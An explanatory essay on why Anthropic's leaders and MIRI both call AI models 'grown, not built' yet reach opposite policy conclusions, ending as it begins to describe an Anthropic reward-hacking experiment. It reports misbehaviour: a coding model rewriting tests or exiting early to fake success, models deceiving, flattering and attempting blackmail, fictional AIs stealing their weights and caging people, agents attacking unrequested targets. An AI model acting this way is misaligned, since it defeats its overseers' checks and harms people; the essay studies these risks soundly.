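# AI models are "grown, not built": why lab leaders and MIRI draw opposite conclusions

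## What it means to say that AI models are grown

"Grown, not built" is a common description of how companies make large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to a user's text. Engineers write the program that sets the weights and choose the data it uses, but they do not choose the weights themselves and cannot explain in any detail why a particular set produces a particular behaviour. The comparisons below with plants, bacteria and children are attempts to explain this to people who assume that the makers of a machine must know how it works.

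Leaders of Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both describe AI models as grown, but they disagree about what should follow. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders include its chief executive Dario Amodei, the researcher Chris Olah and the former technology journalist Jack Clark, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's leaders conclude that companies can go on developing more capable models if safety research keeps up. MIRI is a nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, have studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they conclude that governments must halt the work by treaty before anyone reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially every mental task.

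### Training, step by step

Before training a model, engineers choose an architecture, the pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output. Current language models usually use a variant of the Transformer. A program then sets the billions of weights in the architecture to random values, so at this stage the model answers any prompt with gibberish.

In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The training program takes a passage from a huge collection of writing and has the model predict what comes next by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Suppose the passage is "Water freezes at zero degrees" and the next token in the original is "Celsius". A barely trained model might give "Celsius" a probability of one in a thousand. The program converts that probability into an error score, the loss, by taking its natural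 logarithm and reversing the sign. The loss is about 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand, about 0.7 for one half, and zero for certainty.

The program then calculates, for each weight separately, how the loss would have changed if that weight had been slightly larger. Mathematicians call the resulting number a gradient. The rule for adjusting the weight fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

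The rule lowers a weight if a larger value would have increased the error, and raises it if a larger value would have reduced the error. A weight that had little effect on the error hardly changes. Engineers call this gradient descent. Each step is very small, so one round barely changes the model. The program then repeats the cycle on more text, billions of times according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). For a large model, this takes months and trillions of words, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book.

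Nobody writes anything about grammar, chemistry or arithmetic into the program. Weights that capture some regularity in these subjects predict text slightly better, so the adjustments tend to produce them. Which combination of weights results depends on the random starting values, the data and the order of the steps, and no person reviews the selection.

A pretrained model continues text, so it makes an awkward assistant. In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the same weights to get the behaviour they want. They may have people compare pairs of answers and then make the preferred kind more likely. They may also give the model tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to pass a test, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, described another method in a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript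 for Dario Amodei*). Researchers write down traits that the model should have. The model then generates questions users might ask that are relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, all without examples from humans.

Askell also gave an example of how imprecise training is. Claude, she said, sometimes gives way when a user "corrects" it on something it had right. Developers cannot write a rule such as "give way only when the user is right" into the weights. They can train against the habit, but a model that learns to stand its ground will also do so when the user is right and the model is wrong, which people find more annoying. She therefore thinks of each such change as a choice between kinds of error.

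### How this differs from ordinary software

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei points out that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human programmed it to. If the tip goes to the wrong driver, a programmer can look for the line responsible and change it. When a model summarises a financial document and gets a figure wrong, no such line exists. Someone wrote each part of a conventional program with a purpose in mind, and another engineer can usually work out that purpose by reading the code. This is true even of large programs, which also surprise their authors and which few people fully understand.

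Olah (2023) made the comparison more exact in his February talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software engineers start with a plan and write source code that humans can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that the machine runs. Developers of neural networks, the type of program that all these models are, start with a training objective and get the finished weights directly, with no source code in between. Olah's field, interpretability, tries to work out from a model's internals what it computes and why. In terms of his comparison, its researchers want to produce a readable program from the weights.

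AI researchers do write ordinary, readable code, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this code is the machinery that adjusts the numbers, and the AI is what comes out of it. Engineers experiment with that machinery, compare notes with their peers and collect tricks that yield more capable models. An engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may take it to mean that nobody understands how to train one, and object with some reason. These are separate kinds of knowledge, and the field knows far more about how to train AIs than about what goes on inside them.

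The gap between them has already mattered in politics. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, meaning the opacity of AI models' reasoning. Researchers who work on that problem at the leading labs publicly rejected the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares recount this in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the book's website, and answer the title question "No."

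### The history of the phrase

Among Anthropic's founders, the image is Olah's, and he developed it over several years. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he started from the puzzle that neural networks could classify images and translate text, though no human knew how to write a program that did either. If an alien organism with such abilities had landed on Earth, he said, biologists would be fighting for the right to study it. He was already calling the architecture "scaffolding."

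Olah gave Fridman the full comparison in late 2024: "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them." He compared the architecture to a scaffold on which the model's internal mechanisms grow, and the training objective to the light they grow towards. People create both, but the result is, in his words, an "almost biological entity or organism", which researchers then have to study much as biologists study a cell. He added that people in his field tend to assume gradient descent is smarter than they are, so they try not to guess in advance what they will find.

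Amodei brought the phrase to a wider public in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He attributes it to Olah, who is "fond of saying" that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built", with internal mechanisms that emerge without anyone directly designing them. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and lists in a footnote what the grower controls. A plant's grower chooses the species, water and sunlight and can direct its growth with a trellis, much as a developer chooses a model's architecture, broad type of data and training algorithm. These conditions roughly determine where the plant grows, but its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even afterwards.

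It is unclear who first used the phrase "grown, not built". An explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Story So Far*, puts it in quotation marks, which suggests it was already in circulation. It is also unclear whether the leaders of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the other two best-known frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models), describe their models this way. The lack of understanding behind the phrase is not unique to Anthropic, however. The lab researchers who contradicted Andreessen Horowitz were defending the same point. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview recorded in July 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire says he wants engineers to design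 networks intentionally instead of growing them from data. This is also a sales pitch, since Goodfire sells tools for that purpose.

### Later uses at Anthropic and MIRI

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given at an AI conference in Berkeley and published in October, Clark (2025) calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". He says that developers combine the right initial conditions with a scaffold, and something grows that is too complex for anyone to have designed. Clark uses the image with more alarm than Amodei does. He tells his audience that they are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature", and that larger and more complicated systems seem to show more awareness that they are things. He explains in a preamble that these signs of awareness worry him whether or not models are really conscious, because they come from something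 complicated inside the system that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict. In the same speech he says he is optimistic about alignment, meaning getting AI systems to have the goals and conduct their developers intend, but warns that success is not certain.

In January 2026 Amodei made the comparison again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that training AI systems to follow human instructions is "more an art than a science", closer to growing something than to building it. He uses the unpredictability of grown systems to argue against confidence in either direction. He answers people who think an AI could no more turn on its owners than a robot vacuum cleaner could by listing things models have already done: they have developed obsessions, flattered users, deceived, attempted blackmail and cheated by hacking the software environments in which they worked. He also disagrees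 with pessimists who think training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, because he thinks AI behaviour is too hard to predict from first principles for anyone to be so sure.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the description as the first step in an argument that AI development is heading for disaster. The second chapter of their book is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and on its online resource page they contrast AI with "traditional handcrafted software" and deny that it is just another tool. As Kraus reports the argument, nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviours they encode. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. According to the summary in AI Frontiers, AI research began as an attempt to discover the principles of intelligence and build from them, much as aeronautical engineers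 study which shapes make good wings. Progress was slow, and the field switched to a method that works without the principles. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it got intelligent machines without the understanding it had set out to find.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares began his argument about extinction from AI by saying that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that making them is "a bit like growing an organism". For readers who want to check the claim against a real system, he and Yudkowsky describe how Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, works in *A Full Description of an LLM*.

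### What the shared description contains

All of these people agree that no one designed the mechanisms by which a model produces its answers, that no one can at present fully work out those mechanisms from the weights, and that a model may therefore do things its developers never intended. Clark's favourite example is from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI and wrote about a program that was learning to play a boat-racing videogame. The program was rewarded for its score, and it learned to circle in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-score barrel again and again, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race.

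The word "fully" matters in the second point, because researchers can read parts of some models. In his 2021 interview, Olah said his team understood certain small pieces well enough to write the weights by hand. The largest piece anyone had carefully understood at that time had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah also reported that the same features and connections tend to form in different image-recognition networks, even when their training data and architectures differ. So a network's growth is more regular than the comparison with a plant might suggest.

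The wordings differ in how much control they attribute to the grower. "Grown more than they are built" implies that developers still do some building, and Amodei's trellis illustrates their part. A gardener can't predict where any leaf will grow but still chooses what to plant and which wall it will climb. If choices of data and training objective work like a trellis, developers can steer a model even though they can't read its insides. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention growing conditions, namely water, soil and sunlight, but to make the opposite point. They argue that a plant will grow for someone who knows nothing about DNA or photosynthesis, so success at growing it isn't evidence of understanding it.

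Their detailed claim is milder than the phrase "grown, not crafted" suggests. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they write that engineers who do not understand the AIs they grow have "far less ability" to shape how those AIs behave, rather than none. Their separate claim about goals addresses how much ability remains. They argue that training rewards whatever inner mechanism happens to work, so developers cannot rely on it to instil the goal they had in mind. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, adds that if people crafted AIs, an engineer could at least try to build in the aim of genuinely helping the user.

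The two sides also differ on how long this ignorance will last. Amodei calls it unprecedented in the history of technology and close to unacceptable in very powerful systems, but he expects interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. He also believes nobody can stop the technology's progress. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge progress in interpretability but object that being able to see a problem does not mean being able to fix it.

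Both sides use human evolution as an analogy. In his footnote about the trellis, Amodei lists it with economies and snowflakes among the systems that people understand, "and sometimes control", in principle but not in detail. He gives these systems as parallels to AI models, whose inner mechanisms, he writes, people understand poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main analogy for AI training because it selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who care about other things.

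## Two arguments from the same starting point

The description that Anthropic's leaders and MIRI share is mostly about what people do not know about AI models. It does not indicate which surprises to expect, how much harm they would do, or whether there will be time to deal with them. Growing something can turn out well or badly. People bred wolves into dogs without knowing about genes, and people have also died of microbes that laboratories grew on purpose. Each side therefore has to add premises about AI before it can reach a policy.

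Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to arguing from the "grown, not built" description alone. As AI Frontiers summarises their reasoning, training could produce a huge range of inner drives, and only a very narrow set would fit with human flourishing in all circumstances, so training is very unlikely to produce that set. This treats the result of training rather like a random draw from the whole range. Amodei gives a reason to doubt that in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and that post-training mostly selects from these. A draw from that smaller collection could still go badly, but the odds would be different.

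### MIRI's argument for a halt

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI models, and nobody can fully read the mechanisms inside them.
2. Training does not reliably give a model the goals its developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would kill everyone.
4. Developers would get no second try, because the first failure that mattered would be fatal.
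5. Research will not solve these problems before someone builds a superintelligence.
6. Governments can stop the work by international agreement.

From these premises, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt the work.

The claim that wrong goals would be fatal does not depend on malice. According to AI Frontiers, the authors compare humanity's position to that of orangutans, whose habitat people destroy for the land even though most people wish them well. The claim also assumes that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. To support this, the authors point to the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can be confident that it will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make.

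Kraus reports that the argument that there is no second try uses a comparison with space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can safely test weaker systems, but argue that success with a system too weak to kill anyone is poor evidence about one that could kill everyone, because the two operate under different conditions.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that a treaty would work, which is the argument's last premise. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty defends that premise by pointing to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to the small number of companies that make advanced AI chips.

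### The lab leaders' argument for careful development

Amodei has published the fullest version of the other argument:

1. Developers grow AI models, and nobody can fully read the mechanisms inside them.
2. Training shapes models well enough for people to work with them.
3. Faults show up, and developers can correct them as models improve.
4. Safety research, with help from AI, can catch up if developers slow down enough.
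5. Nobody can achieve a full halt.

He concludes that careful developers should stay at the frontier.

The condition about slowing down is recent. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping "or even substantially slowing" the technology was "fundamentally untenable". He allowed only for a slight moderation, in which democratic countries would deny chips to authoritarian ones and use the lead this gave them to build more carefully. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

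Amodei also said he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time for interpretability, testing and better-run operations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing.

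Even if a halt is impossible, careful developers should be at the frontier only if their presence reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave one reason to think it does, arguing that the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to such models. Amodei adds a second, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, rival companies become much more interested in that practice.

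He concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to improve everyone's standards. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

### Where the two arguments conflict

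| Question | MIRI | Lab leaders | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do models come about? | Developers grow them | Developers grow them | None |
| Does training instil the intended goals? | Not reliably | Well enough to work with | Degree |
| What would a superintelligence with wrong goals do? | Kill everyone | Possibly take over, depending on the goals | Degree |
| Can developers learn from failures in time? | Not from the one that counts | Yes, from earlier models | Outright, though Amodei concedes part of MIRI's case |
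| Will safety research be ready? | No | It can be, at a slower pace and with help from AI | Outright |
| Can governments stop development? | Yes | No | Outright |

Both sides accept that training can fail. Amodei sees no argument from first principles that shows misalignment is even probable, but he calls it a real risk that is not trivial to address. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers have some influence over how their models behave. The two sides disagree about how often training goes wrong and how far the resulting goals are from the intended ones.

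The two sides agree even more closely on what a hostile AI could do. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so for him the risk depends almost entirely on what the models would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about a more powerful AI, one "smarter than humanity collectively", but they think that even an AI about as clever as a human genius would win.

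The disagreement about second tries is smaller than the numbered steps suggest, because Amodei accepts a milder form of MIRI's premise. He expects hidden faults to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it then has many more ways to act, including ways to deceive people. He also writes that some faults may become evident only "when it is too late". He still believes that developers can learn enough from weaker models to avoid most such faults, while Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect those lessons to hold for more powerful ones.

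The two sides cannot both be right about whether research can succeed or whether a halt is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity cannot solve the alignment problem with anything like its current knowledge and skill, and that an AI able to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. Amodei expects research to make the risks manageable. He also sees no way to make authoritarian countries stop, since AI has enormous military and economic value and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't," and that a crisis or near miss could change states' minds quickly.

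### The questions Kraus finds unsettled

In his Lawfare review, Kraus argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. He raises these questions about MIRI's argument, but they are also useful for testing Amodei's.

Both arguments depend equally on how hard alignment is. If nobody knows, then MIRI has not shown that research will fail and Amodei has not shown that it can succeed. Kraus's main reason for optimism is that near-future AI might be safe to use and capable enough to contribute useful ideas to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds that rather bold, and it is a much stronger claim than the shared description supports. People often check results they could not have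 produced themselves, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why alignment is different.

Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win. In the book, a fictional AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and biology labs would make each of these steps harder, and that billions of other capable AI agents might resist. Amodei is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares here. He warns that companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, so a balance of power among AIs might not protect anyone. Kraus's doubt therefore challenges both camps and does little to explain why they disagree.

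The period before superhuman AI matters more to their disagreement. Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, while its makers do no real safety testing and nobody ever suspects AI of causing the plague. He thinks a world with such a system would be more alert. The events of 2026 support Kraus up to a point. An attack by AI agents helped persuade Amodei to slow down, but he proposed pacing, which is far less than a halt.

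He also asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could kill everyone. He suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Some system would still be the first that could take over, but the system before it would be a much better guide to it, provided that the earlier system showed its real behaviour in tests. Amodei notes one reason it might not, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some pre-release tests that it was being tested.

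### The conditions on each conclusion

The book's central claim has two conditions that its title leaves out. Kraus quotes the claim as applying to a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The second condition relates to the idea that models are grown. The claim doesn't cover a superintelligence that people had designed and understood. In its treaty summary, MIRI words the danger more cautiously, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of using present methods. It also says that the treaty would give researchers time to work on "the safe design of superhuman minds". MIRI thus opposes building superintelligence now, but leaves open that people might one day do it safely.

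The word "remotely" makes it hard to say when that day would come. Developers change their methods all the time. If interpretability became as reliable as Amodei expects, they would still grow models by gradient descent but would understand the result better. It is unclear from the book's wording whether that would be enough.

Anthropic stated its own conditions in March 2023, when it described three kinds of scenario according to how hard safety turns out to be:

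- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques, such as training on people's preferences between answers, are already largely sufficient for alignment.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, and so must not develop one.

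Anthropic wrote in 2023 that in a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to show that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the effort might go into safety research while AI progress halted, which is close to what MIRI now proposes. Anthropic therefore accepted that something like a halt would be right if MIRI's premises were true, but it was uncertain whether they were.

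Anthropic also explained why it might be hard to tell which scenario we are in. A pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and a model that passes even very hard tests might be well aligned or might be pretending to be. Anthropic's main hope for telling the difference was interpretability. Until there was sufficient evidence, the company advised always acting on the assumption that the scenario might still be pessimistic.

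Amodei's November essay keeps the condition but shifts the burden of proof. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The 2023 rule required evidence before anyone could relax, whereas here Anthropic would stop only after a change of belief. Mowshowitz objects that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. The audits, government tests and embedded outside evaluators that Amodei proposes in the same essay could supply some of the evidence, but there would still need to be a standard for deciding when it was bad enough to stop.

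### Which premise would change each conclusion

MIRI's argument for a halt needs all of its premises. The claim that there is no second try matters most, because it makes the other dangers so hard to deal with. If developers could learn from failures, they could correct wrong goals, and researchers wouldn't have to finish their work before anyone built a superintelligence. If only the premise about governments were false, Yudkowsky and Soares could still believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they could no longer offer a halt as the remedy.

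Amodei might not support stopping AI development even with a workable treaty. He gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. A treaty that bound every country would address only the first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes he would not.

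Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Yet he also wrote in January that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If he is right, Anthropic's withdrawal would leave most of the danger in place, and governments would have to achieve the halt that he considers infeasible. Anthropic's strategy also depends on this point. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls it a "calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

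Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, bases his policy proposal largely on an estimate of how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how with high confidence, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks safety probably requires an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

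## How far training decides what a model wants

The two arguments first diverge over how closely a model's goals follow from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares trust this connection much less than Amodei does. "Goal" and "want" are loose words when applied to a machine, and neither argument requires that the machine have feelings. Here, a model has a goal if its actions tend to bring about the same outcome in many different situations, including when the usual way of reaching it is blocked.

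### Why good behaviour leaves a model's goals open

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights according to what the model does, with no separate measure of why it does it. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The training could produce a model that aims to write working software, to pass tests, or to win approval from whoever reviews the code. As long as writing working software is the only way to pass the tests and please the reviewer, all three models would earn the same reward, so the training would not favour any of them.

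The difference appears once the model can edit the tests. A model that aims to write working software has no reason to edit them. A model that aims to pass tests will rewrite them, and one that aims for approval will rewrite them if nobody is likely to notice. Developers who catch this can penalise it. But a model that then leaves the tests alone may have come to aim at good software, or it may only have learned that people catch this trick.

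The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", builds on this gap. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote its central passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. In that passage, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish four things: what AI executives imagine they are commanding, what the training actually rewards, the preferences that develop inside the AI, and how the AI pursues those preferences once it has more power. They expect no simple relationship between what the executives want and the other three, and conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

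To illustrate this, they invent a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander retells the story in his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest version, Mink learns exactly what its makers rewarded. Once it is superintelligent, it puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day and express delight. The authors then add complications:

- With a minor one, Mink prefers artificial chat partners to human ones, so it kills everybody and builds its own.
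- With a modest one, strings of nonsense set off its sense of an engaging chat more strongly than any real chat does, and it spends eternity receiving nonsense.
- With a big one, it turns out to prefer angry partners, for no reason anybody could have guessed.

The simplest version of Mink is a warning about choosing the wrong target. In the others, the model doesn't even acquire the chosen target. While Mink is weak, all the versions behave alike and say they want good chats with people, because saying so keeps their makers happy. Mink need not be lying. Alexander compares it to a woman who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants ordinary pleasures.

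Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every such complication would be fatal. If all the complications appeared early and had easy solutions, they write, they would warn only about what happens "if any fool builds it". Their stronger warning depends on some complications being hard to spot or fix, and on others arising only after an AI has reflected at length, revised itself or built other AIs. Developers have no direct evidence about those late stages, because no model has reached them. In the fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some other use of the world's resources would satisfy almost any odd set of preferences better than a population of happy, free humans would.

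### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it gave people hunger, lust, curiosity and a taste for status rather than the aim of leaving more copies. In the conditions where their ancestors lived, those drives led to surviving children. Yudkowsky explained this long before the book in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, arguing that an organism carries out the habits evolution left it with instead of working out what would spread its genes. He compared the organism to a toaster, which does not contain its designer's intelligence and will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf.

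Conditions then changed. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people's ancestors could eat, and people enjoy it even when the extra calories harm them. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alien who knows only that humans needed energy-rich food. The alien might expect them to love bear fat with honey and salt. It would have trouble predicting ice cream, and more trouble predicting sucralose, a sweetener people like although it gives them hardly any energy. Contraception similarly separated sex from having children. People's drives had not changed much, but they had new ways to satisfy them.

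Someone who knows the outcome can usually tell a story that connects it to reproduction. Alexander gives the example of founding a billion-dollar company, which raises a person's status, and status used to help people find mates. Nobody could have predicted that, and most people today have far fewer children than they could.

Human evolution is a real case in which a process selected for one thing and produced minds that understand what it selected for but mostly don't care about it. But one case isn't enough to show how often the same thing would happen under different kinds of selection, so critics of the book have concentrated on how AI training differs from evolution.

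The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks the analogy between evolution and training is fine for explaining that a model may not do what it was trained to do when conditions change, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Developers try to produce models that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in new environments. Developers can also observe a model in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, look inside it to some extent, and train against any general desire for power, a trait that evolution often rewarded.

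Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to training a program that in turn trains a network, so quirks in the final network are unsurprising. They think learning in a human brain is a better analogy for gradient descent, since it also changes the connections that produce behaviour. As an example where "You do get what you train for," they say that somebody who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

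Their point about the genome weakens the analogy considerably. Evolution worked through a narrow channel, which partly explains the distance between its "target" and human motives. But being able to adjust every weight doesn't guarantee control over a model's goals, because the adjustments are only as precise as the reward signal allows. In the coding example, the signal was identical for three different aims, so adjusting the weights more finely would not have separated them.

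The example of lending also supports them less than it first appears to. Children absorb the norms of a culture using a brain that evolution made very ready to learn norms from other people, and developers have to produce that readiness through training as well. Medieval Christian merchants grew up with such a ban on interest, and many learned it well enough to keep to its wording while devising contracts that earned them much the same return under another name.

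MacAskill's points mostly concern what developers can do between and during training runs, so they bear on whether developers will find and remove complications. A defender of the book can answer that developers already have all these tools and their models still flatter, cheat and deceive. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that the tools are imperfect, while the book's argument requires them to fail on the faults that matter most. Selective breeding might be a better comparison than natural selection, since breeders look at their animals and choose with a purpose. But it leaves out a change that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because bred animals never become able to take control from their breeders.

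### Amodei's reply: models take on characters

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei answers a related argument about power. Developers train models on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and having more power would help with nearly all of them. The pessimist infers that a model will learn to seek power, either for its own sake or as a routine step in any job, and will eventually take power from people. Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof.

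He says the argument hides several assumptions, and he discusses at length the assumption that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and calculates the best way to reach it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier and bring many personas from pretraining, where predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument requires capturing how different kinds of people talk and act. Besides selecting among these personas, post-training can teach a model how to go about its tasks, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone. This is partly why Anthropic gives Claude a written constitution that describes a character.

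Amodei thinks the personas could be dangerous. A model trained on many stories in which AIs rebel might come to expect the same of itself. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for the way people treat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. Power-seeking could also come from a persona, just as some people simply enjoy being masterminds. Amodei thinks some of a model's odd behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and some of those will be destructive. He calls this a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimists' case, and says it concerns him.

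Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a clear strawman, since power is useful for almost any goal or mixture of goals. Yudkowsky also denies that his argument assumes a single goal. He says he and his colleagues talked about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal makes the mechanics easier to explain. A superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would lead to the same result. It would eventually have enough of most of these things, and nearly all the remaining resources would go to whichever one took longest to satisfy it. On this view, Yudkowsky has openly argued for the narrow focus that Amodei calls a hidden assumption, and Amodei's essay doesn't address that argument.

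Yudkowsky is right that having more goals gives no protection by itself. Amodei also attacks a different argument from the one in the book's fourth chapter. The chapter's argument requires only that the model ends up with some strange preferences and later has enough power to act on them, not that training teaches it to love power.

Even so, Yudkowsky's reply leaves half of Amodei's objection unanswered. The paperclip argument is about a *consequentialist* superintelligence, one that chooses whichever actions will lead to the outcome it most wants. A coding model might instead work from habits that training has reinforced, such as reading the error message, finding the fault and running the tests. It could understand an argument that taking over the world would help it finish the software, and still just keep working on the software. Similarly, many people can state a sound argument for giving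 away most of their income but don't feel moved to do it.

Those who side with Yudkowsky reply that habits aren't enough for a project nobody has done before, so an AI that can carry out such projects must be able to reason from the outcome back to the steps. They add that if some developers built a capable AI without this tendency, others could probably build a stronger one that had it. Amodei lends this some support when he says that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. If he is right, today's messy personas are weaker evidence about the systems both sides worry about than about the ones people use now.

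### A model that learned to cheat

Both sides of this dispute can claim support from an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025 as *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training that reinforces successful attempts.

The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through invented documents added to its training text or through its instructions. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests seem to have passed. The researchers then trained the model on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train Claude, choosing ones where such tricks would work.

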